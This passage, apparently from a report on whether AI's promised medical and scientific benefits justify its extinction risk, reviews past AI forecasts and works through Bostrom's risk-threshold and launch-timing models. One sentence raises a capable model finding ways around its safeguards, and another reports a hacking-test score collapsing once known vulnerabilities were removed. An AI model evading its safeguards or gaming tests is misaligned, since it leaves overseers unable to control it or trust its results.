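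AI may also weaken doctors' skills, which would offset some of its benefits. Colonoscopy with AI finds more of the growths that can turn into cancer. But a 2025 study of four Polish centers found that after doctors had got used to the AI, they detected growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study was not randomized, and other things may have changed in those months. A loss of skill might not matter at a hospital whose AI never breaks down, but any calculation of the benefit to a population would have to include the patients whose doctors had lost some of their skill.

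### What this record does for each side

AI has already produced valuable results in medicine and mathematics. Jeff Leiden of Vertex was unimpressed by the AI firms his company had evaluated, but Insilico's drug rentosertib has reached phase III trials. The mathematical results of October 2026 are stronger evidence against skeptics, because a model produced them mostly from single prompts, on questions experts had been unable to solve.

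Many critics can accept that these benefits are real, though. Hanna and Bender object to the pursuit of AGI and the power it gives a few companies, and software that reads mammograms is not AGI. They might point out that promoters use the success of specialized systems to make AGI look good. A promoter who cites AlphaFold as a reason to hurry toward superintelligence has to explain why the next AlphaFold would need superintelligence rather than more specialized systems.

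Promoters can reasonably reply that general-purpose models are now producing discoveries of their own, and are improving much faster than trials can test them. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. The software it evaluated already existed when it began, so its result probably understates what today's systems could do.

But the same delay weakens the promise of ending four diseases by 2036. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it in a suitable form, while finding out whether a woman will develop breast cancer within two years can take up to two years. The record so far supports Amodei's expectation that AI will speed up research, but it offers hardly any evidence that cures will follow within a decade, as he also expects. A successful phase III trial of rentosertib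 could add a little, though only for one treatment of one disease, which isn't among the four he named.

These successes also can't show whether a given risk of catastrophe is worth running. If every developer stopped training larger models tomorrow, radiologists would keep their software and biologists would keep AlphaFold's 200 million structures, so these benefits are no reason to accept a new danger. Only additional benefits that require more powerful AI, or would come sooner with it, could justify that danger. Past success makes such benefits more likely, since a model that can invent a new construction in mathematics might one day invent a new treatment in medicine. It also makes the danger more credible, because such a model might find ways around its safeguards that nobody had thought of.

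## How past forecasts by promoters and skeptics have fared

Nobody can yet check Amodei's forecast that AI will end four diseases by 2036. But people have been predicting what AI will do since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. If promoters have usually been too optimistic, that is a reason to discount what they promise now. Critics also make forecasts when they say that AI is about to stall or cannot do some kind of work, and those forecasts should be judged by the same standard.

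### Scoring forecasts fairly

People can easily score forecasts unfairly without meaning to. An admirer can interpret a vague forecast to fit whatever happened, and an opponent can interpret it as wrong. Forecasters should therefore fix the wording, the date and preferably the judge in advance. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who doubts many claims about AI, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on January 1, 2018, some reaching as far as 2050. He first graded them publicly a year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), and has done so annually since.

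Anyone scoring a person's forecasts also has to count all of them. People remember the ones that were extremely wrong or surprisingly right, and those are a poor guide to the rest.

Even a complete count of correct and incorrect forecasts doesn't measure skill, because easy forecasts come true more often. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded well-known forecasters, gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, but Caplan had mostly bet against other people's rash predictions.

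Forecasts of AI's capabilities need to be scored separately from forecasts of its benefits, because AI can gain the predicted capabilities without producing the predicted benefits.

### Radiologists and Watson

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. A fuller quotation in The New Republic includes his caveat, which people usually leave out, that it might take ten.

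The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was partly right, as the results of Google's mammography system suggest, but radiologists do much more than look for tumors in images. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since admitted that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, though he still thinks he had the direction right. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) gives the example of a Mayo Clinic radiologist who worked on an AI tool for measuring kidneys. It spares her a quarter to half an hour per image.

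Hinton's advice was bad. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The young doctor who wrote the New Republic article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. If medical schools had listened to him, countries that are already short of radiologists would have even fewer.

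IBM made a grander promise for Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* found that the company had marketed it heavily without publishing any scientific paper on how it affected doctors or patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained IBM slides from the previous summer that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Doctors at a New York cancer hospital had helped train the system on hypothetical patients instead of real ones. Fortune (2018) adds that no patient was harmed and that IBM called STAT's report inaccurate and out of date.

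Watson had some good results. By then 230 hospitals were using it, and in one study it agreed with a hospital's own specialists on more than 90% of breast cancer decisions, according to The Daily Dot. But it could improve on the specialists' choice of treatment only when it disagreed with them, and in those cases Watson may have been the one that was wrong. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. The company never set a date for its revolution or a way to measure it, so a strict count of past forecasts would have to leave it out, which is a good reason to distrust promises of that kind.

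### Ray Kurzweil's long list

Unlike most promoters, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has published dozens of predictions with dates attached. By his own count, 127 out of 147 came true, or 86%. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), volunteers judged 172 of his statements about 2009, all from a book he published in 1999. One group's verdicts were "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time, and another group's 30%. Volunteers who later judged 105 of his predictions for 2019 rated about a quarter true or weakly true and half plainly false. Luu graded a different list more strictly and put his accuracy at 7%.

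Part of the disagreement is about how to count predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be conventional. The scorers treated this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil credit for one correct prediction.

Still, most of Kurzweil's predictions were specific enough that a 30% success rate is much better than guessing. He expected a computer to beat the best human chess players by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. One reader who had graded earlier predictions thought Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, which changed less than he expected.

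Kurzweil's forecasts of longer life did especially badly. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged. Luu points out that American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year at the time. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

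### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

Kurzweil's moving date fits a common suspicion that promoters expect the technology to arrive shortly before they would otherwise die. The writer Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested it on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

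Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's year of death for 55 of these predictions, and they compared it with the year in which that person expected AI. If the law held, most of the differences would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55 differences (22%) were five years or less. They didn't calculate how many would fall in that range by chance, but a strong bias would have put far more there.

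AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test. A 30-year-old who hopes that AI will arrive when she is 80 should predict a wait of 50 years, and a 70-year-old with the same hope should predict ten. If forecasts followed such hopes, older people would predict much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

A simpler count also gives little support to the idea that people tend to expect AI at some point in their lives, even if not right at the end. The count used each person's earliest prediction and assumed that most people live to 80. Nineteen of 46 people predicted AI within their expected lifetime, and 27 predicted it later.

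Armstrong and Sotala found weak evidence of another bias, toward dates close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but far enough away that the predictor may retire before anyone can prove the prediction wrong. About a third of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts predicted no differently from amateurs, but that finding rests on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had treated a column in their spreadsheet as showing who was an expert, when it recorded how people had reached their predictions. As a result, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. It doesn't affect the lifetime test, which never used that column.

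When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by researchers working on human-level AI were for 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. This may be a selection effect, since people who think human-level AI is a century off have less reason to make a career of working on it.

These results count against the idea that fear of death drives AI predictions in general, but they are weaker evidence about promises of longer life. AI Impacts notes that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from dying, whereas uploading a mind to a computer might. The computer scientist Pattie Maes reportedly found that people who predicted uploading expected it at about the time they would turn 70, but nobody kept her data. A forecast that AI will cure cancer or double the human lifespan is more like a forecast of uploading, and nobody seems to have run the same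 test on those forecasts.

### Skeptics who were wrong about mathematics

Skeptics have been right before. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the 1956 Dartmouth conference and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. The Dartmouth organizers thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time would soon stall, and he was mostly right for a couple of decades.

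Recent skeptics have done much worse. The clearest evidence is in mathematics, where it is easy to tell whether a problem has been solved. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps private. When Epoch launched it in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected its hardest problems to resist AI for several years at least. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder tier, Tier 4, where the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

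OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have inflated GPT-5.4 Pro's score, since the model did better on the problems OpenAI could not see (55%) than on the ones it could (25%). But high scores on one test don't always carry over to others. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 100% on a test of hacking skill and only 39% after the testers rebuilt the test without historical vulnerabilities.

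In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by March 2030. The bet makes his skeptical forecast easier to check than most. Under the terms set out in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI had to work alone, on no more than $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt himself would be the judge.

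Daniel Litt staked $750 against $250 in a bet against AI's math skills, which made sense only if he gave AI less than a 25% chance of meeting the bet's condition. By February 2026 he had written "I now expect to lose this bet", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, with more than three years to go. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* notes that no AI had yet published a paper in the *Annals*. Litt agreed that the condition was still unmet, so the bet would have stayed open under strict scoring.

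Besiroglu had been on the losing side of an earlier bet. In 2022 he and Matthew Barnett bet that by January 2026 AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones, such as scoring 90% on a test of competition mathematics. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes one of the pair, who expected to lose. He admitted that he had thought AI was further away than it was, and that he could have seen this by simply extending past trends.

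The biggest apparent miss concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In July 2025 Litt asked whether an AI proof of it was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). Sixteen months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved it. Litt was describing only what people could foresee at the time, so it would be unfair to count his answer as a failed forecast.

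*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that as late as July 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the date of a proof in the 2040s, and just before the proof their forecast was around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

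### Changed minds and open forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been moderately skeptical. In July 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

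Progress in mathematics was a major reason. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove things but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where a company mostly wants to know which of many possible tweaks improves a model, and can find out by trying them.

Patel's reversal doesn't prove his earlier forecasts wrong, since none of their dates has passed. He also still has some doubts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already do all office work.

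Many experts expect a much longer wait. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals (those better than 90% of their peers) in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on other questions, said 2047. They answered before the acceleration that Amodei reported in September, so some may have changed their minds.

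Other forecasts can be checked sooner. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, records a disagreement between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether AI will rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year.

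### Wrong dates and their motives

Kurzweil's lists and Armstrong and Sotala's database are the most complete sets of forecasts here. Most of the other cases were chosen because they are famous, so averaging them would not give a reliable success rate. Promoters have often predicted correctly what software would be able to do, though they tended to expect it too early. Their forecasts of its benefits for patients and lifespans have mostly failed. Skeptics have recently been badly wrong about AI's abilities, particularly in mathematics, but those who doubted that it would quickly transform medicine have been right so far. Amodei's predictions about how capable AI will become therefore deserve more trust than his dates for cures.

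These errors can be explained without assuming that the forecasters believed what they wanted to believe. Kurzweil has openly said he hopes to live indefinitely, and he predicted that medicine would soon make this possible. But Luu traces Kurzweil's mistakes to a belief that progress in nearly everything is exponential, and someone with that belief could make the same mistakes without wanting to live indefinitely. Litt also had a possible motive, since he bet that AI could not do the work he does for a living. He says he was wrong because he expected AI to do mathematics more as people do. He thinks the models still lack many of a mathematician's skills, but are so far ahead in others that they can often manage without the ones they lack.

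## How a promised benefit is used to justify a risk of extinction

Promoters who cite cures as a reason to hurry rarely say how large a risk the cures would be worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to work this out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He finds that, for their own sakes, they should often accept a high chance that it kills them all.

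Bostrom isn't a developer, and he did as much as anyone to make the danger of AI a respectable subject, notably in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and that Bostrom's paper came as a bit of a shock.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can have an operation that might kill him today or go without it and probably die within months. He thinks Russian roulette is a poor comparison because someone who declines to play goes home unharmed.

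Much of the comparison's appeal comes from how little this patient has to lose. If he has six months left and the operation would give him seventeen and a half years, it multiplies his remaining life by 35. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years, so superintelligence would have to provide 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom uses, to multiply that person's remaining life by as much.

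Bostrom also limits whose interests count. For this paper, he adopts a person-affecting view, judging a choice by its effects on people who exist now and excluding people who might be born later. He leaves the alternative, which he calls impersonal, for future work.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, though his later models allow for waiting. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

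Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below the acceptable-risk threshold of about 97%, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the calculation still favors going ahead.

Bostrom's general formula also allows for changes in how good life is:

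threshold = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1 in 40), and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The weights q₀ and q₁ represent quality of life before and after the launch. Dividing each weight by the matching death rate gives a person's expected quality-adjusted years of life, and the formula compares the two results.

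Bostrom's formula accounts for the promise of abundance by weighting years of life by their quality. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as well as 35 times as long, the highest acceptable risk of extinction rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%. But if people live no longer than they do now and simply enjoy their 40 years twice as much, the formula still justifies a risk of up to 50% that everyone dies. Bostrom also requires both quality weights to be positive, so the formula cannot represent a future worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

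He also considers a far more modest promise, in which superintelligence adds 20 years. The threshold is still 33%. The table shows the same arithmetic for two of the promises from earlier sections.

| Promise | Average years left if it comes true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An end to all cancer | 43 | 7% |
| Bostrom's modest case | 60 | 33% |
| Amodei's lifespan of 150, for someone aged 33 | 117 | 66% |
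| Bostrom's main case | 1,400 | 97% |

The first row uses the estimate by Olshansky and colleagues that eliminating cancer would add about three years to American life expectancy. Even by this generous method, a cure for cancer would not justify the 10 to 25 percent risk Amodei has estimated. Ending heart disease and Alzheimer's as well would justify a higher risk by this method, but only a large slowdown in aging would justify one above 50 percent, and there is little evidence yet that anyone can slow aging in people.

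### If the promise may be false

In this model, Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence delivers the extra centuries. Let s be the chance that it does, and suppose people otherwise live their usual 40 years. A successful launch is then worth an average of 40 + 1,360s years, and the threshold becomes 1 − 40/(40 + 1,360s). This calculation is the report's, not Bostrom's.

The last column of the table adds a discount of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses in his later models. With this discount, a year of life counts for less the further away it is, so a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now.

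| Chance s that success brings 1,400 years | Threshold | Threshold with a 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% |

How much risk to accept therefore depends on whether critics are right that the promises are inflated. Lowering the estimated chance of the promised benefit from 10% to 0.1% lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 77% to 3%. Amodei's estimate of the risk lies between those two figures, so the disagreement would decide whether to go ahead.

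But critics can't rely on doubt alone. Without the discount, a person who is 99% sure that superintelligence will not bring 1,400 years of life should still, by this calculation, accept a one-in-four chance of extinction, the top of Amodei's range. A promoter can also make up for any amount of doubt by promising more. One chance in a million of living for a billion years is worth an average of 1,000 extra years, which raises the acceptable risk of extinction back to 96%. A calculation that lets a big enough promise outweigh any doubt is flawed in its form, whatever numbers go into it.

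Discounting future years fixes much of this. At 3% a year, even an endless life is worth less than twice as much as 40 years, so longer life alone can never justify a risk of extinction above 45%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary and that a million or a billion would have served as well. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that his fuller models do not always favor an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years afterward.

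The discount is open to dispute, since many philosophers see no good reason to care less about a year of life just because it comes later. Even with the discount, promoters can raise the threshold by promising a better life as well as a longer one. If they promise a life ten times as good and 35 times as long, a 1% chance of success is worth a 14% risk.

### The people who would never be born

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, a loss that the person-affecting view does not count. Bostrom himself used to treat that loss as the most important consideration. Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom argued that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

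The choice between the two views matters more than any of the other assumptions. In his 2025 essay, Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth, over a million for each person alive now. If all of these people count equally, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the present population. Bostrom's methods can therefore support a threshold of 97% or one far below a millionth, depending on whether unborn people count.

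Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, objects that any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way. He argues that a generation that did so would have risked everything for a slim hope of immortality, and we would probably not be here.

Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight within a more complicated ethics, so its implications are worth working out. He also notes that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. Another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports him by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms.

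Häggström calls the restriction a kind of "deniability clause". If anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can say they follow from the person-affecting view and are not his own. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and putting off the other one, perhaps until it is too late.

The complaint is partly fair. Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold, and Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But he also calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without adding "for people alive today". The AI researcher Jan Kulveit expected readers to remember the surgery analogy and forget the assumptions. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave readers both because it reprinted the abstract, which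 mentions the person-affecting stance in its second sentence.

Critics can also object without counting future people. In 2025 Häggström wrote that he had come to see arguments about people a million years from now as an impractical detour, since an AI that kills everyone by 2030 would kill him and his family. Kulveit points out that living people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that Bostrom's count of life-years leaves out these wishes.

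Bostrom replies that he did consider families. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he hasn't done.

### How much people want extra centuries

The 97% threshold also depends on valuing every year equally, so that 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Häggström doubts that anyone thinks this way. If you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects that they would find the question absurd and would not agree to even a 1% risk.

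Bostrom largely accepts that extra years of life should not all count equally. He writes that few people would take a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, though the bet is exactly even under the simple model. His later models therefore give each extra year less value than the one before, at a rate taken from studies of how people value their health. Applied to the simple model alone, that rate would lower the threshold only from 97% to about 93%.

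One of his fuller models combines this adjustment with the 3% discount and the assumption that life is twice as good after the launch. If waiting would not make AI safer, launching is still the better choice in that model at a 50% risk, but not at 80%. Häggström's imaginary respondents would presumably find 50% almost as absurd as 97%.

People who say they don't care to live past 80 might be wrong about what they would want. They may be imagining decades of illness, while Bostrom is describing decades of health. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. Their relatives and others who might decide for them had expected them to give up more.

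The study is good evidence that old people value being alive, but it fits poorly with the rest of Bostrom's model. A patient who would trade away no more than one month in twelve rates a year of excellent health at most 9% above a year of illness, whereas Bostrom weights life after superintelligence as two or even ten times as good as life now. These patients mostly wanted to keep the time they had, although a world of abundance would perhaps offer much more than good health.

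### Killing most people so that a few live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom mentions that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A reader discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applied this to a hypothetical treatment that gives 3% of people 1,400 years of life but requires killing the other 97% now. The average is 42 years per person, two more than the 40 they would otherwise have, so the treatment passes the test even though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

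The reader argued that the gamble is worse still for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the 3% who survived the killing could have children and rebuild, but nobody would be left if the gamble failed.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, and that it could be highly misleading to say it shows a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the years are distributed and whether later years are worth less, so he went on to build other models. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were identical. Some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

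The reader answered that the later models have the same structure with lower percentages. A model that implies launching is worthwhile at a 32% risk of extinction also implies that killing 32% of people to benefit the rest is worthwhile.

Bostrom's reply describes fairly what he wrote, but it makes an important concession that a rise in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable. If that is right, a promoter who points to the 170,000 people who die every day has not yet justified any particular level of risk. The promoter also has to explain why it is right to gain those years by risking everyone's life, including the lives of people nobody has asked.

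The model also assumes that everyone gets the extra years. The s in the calculation could equally stand for the share of humanity that gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred could afford it, the threshold would fall from 97% to 25%, even if superintelligence worked as its promoters promised.

### A 2% limit

Some people who want AI development to continue would accept far less risk. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

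The benefit Aaronson had in mind was knowledge, not longer life or cures. He imagined a future model proving the Riemann hypothesis or explaining what came before the Big Bang.

Some readers took Aaronson's 2% for his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he had meant the risk he would accept. He then gave an estimate, also around 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favored going ahead with "extreme caution".

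A 2% risk of extinction is far lower than a 97% risk, but in a population of eight billion it still means 160 million deaths on average. In Bostrom's simple model, that risk would be worth taking if superintelligence added just ten months to the average life.

Häggström doesn't say how much risk of extinction would be acceptable, only that the limit is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because philosophers have never agreed on how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

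Häggström's main warning is that a limit such as 2% would be used more than once. If it is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He says that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2%, the risk from each would have to be below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

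The risks may not be independent. If alignment turns out to be easy, most releases will be safe for the same reason, and surviving the first ten would be some evidence that the next will be safe too. The total risk would then be lower than 51%. But later models will be more capable, so the risk from each could grow.

Each new model adds risk, but it may not add a new benefit. Researchers can cure cancer only once, so a developer who cites that cure to justify a 2% risk for one model can't cite it again in full for the next. Bostrom's 1,400 years can also be counted in full only once. He treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, but if it arrives through a long series of releases, his threshold should be compared with the total risk of the series.

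## What a slower or narrower path would cost

Bostrom's 97% threshold comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this as a false choice because people could also build it later. If superintelligence can stop aging in 2030, it can presumably do so in 2040, and everyone still alive in 2040 will get the same extra centuries. Someone who argues for speed can therefore count only what people gain from having the system sooner. Weighing the whole promised future against the risk is a common mistake, because a delay would leave most of that future intact.

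The mistake greatly changes the arithmetic. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so roughly 8% of the people now alive would lose their chance of a cure in a ten-year delay. If ten years of safety work would remove the danger completely, launching now would be better for the average person only with a risk below about 8%.

### The case for haste

Sixty-two million people die each year, roughly the toll of the Second World War. If AI could bring cures forward, any delay would mean more people die shortly before a cure arrives, as Amodei's father did. A participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that people who worry about AI avoid seriously weighing these deaths, even though their own parents might be among them.

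Bostrom also makes an argument about fairness. A healthy 30-year-old can wait twenty years for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old cannot. The old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from a risky launch and often the least time to wait for a safer one. Many people think public policy should give extra weight to the worst off, and doing so would generally move the best launch date earlier.

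Waiting also prolongs the time in which something else could go badly wrong, such as an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence might have prevented. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes this point but adds that delay tends to lower the total risk of extinction if AI is more dangerous than the other threats combined, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous.

### How many deaths AI would prevent, and from what date

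Nobody knows how many of the 170,000 daily deaths AI would prevent. Some are from malaria or tuberculosis, which doctors already know how to treat, and others are from war. A new drug would not prevent these deaths, though a superintelligence might.

The date is just as uncertain. Amodei counts his five to ten years from the point when powerful AI exists, so nobody who dies this year would have lived if developers had hurried a little more last year. A short delay would still lead to deaths later. If the cures would otherwise arrive in ten years, a one-year delay means they arrive in eleven, and people whom they would have saved die in the eleventh year.

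However, delaying AI by a year may delay the cures by less than a year. Researchers could use the time to collect biological data and recruit trial volunteers, both of which limit medical progress however capable the AI is. They would also find some of the cures without AI. In the drug timetables earlier in this account, instant discovery brought an average drug's approval forward by three years. So if scientists would have found a drug anyway, even a permanent ban on the AI would delay it by only those three years.

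If AI would prevent every death, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths, or about 0.8% of humanity. By a rough calculation, the delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A 10% risk would have to fall to about 9.3%.

The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay is much smaller if AI delivers only what Amodei promised investors. Cancer, dementia and diseases of the heart and blood vessels cause roughly half of all deaths, or 31 million a year. If ending these diseases gave each of those people another ten years of life, a year's delay would lose about 310 million years of life. Extinction would lose about 320 billion, or 40 years for each of eight billion people. The delay would therefore save about as many years as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point.

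### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom deals with the choice between sooner and later in a separate model. It keeps the death rates of his simple model, m₀ (1 in 40 a year) before launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after it. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks by a fixed fraction g each year as safety work proceeds. The launch date that gives people now alive the longest average life is

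t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where r = −ln(1 − g), the continuous version of the yearly improvement. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The formula weighs the risk removed by waiting against the lives lost in the meantime. Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting the first year removes five percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5% of the population dies, but half of them would have died in a launch anyway, so the real loss is only about 1.25%, and waiting is clearly better. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%, and another year would remove only about two points, roughly matching the real loss of about 2% of the population. The best time to launch under the formula is therefore at that point, although there is still nearly one chance in five that everyone dies.

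The table gives some of the best waiting times from Bostrom's paper, with and without a discount of 3% a year on future life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Same, discounted | Starting risk 50% | Same, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
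| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

If the starting risk is only 5%, the best wait in these models is never longer than about eight months.

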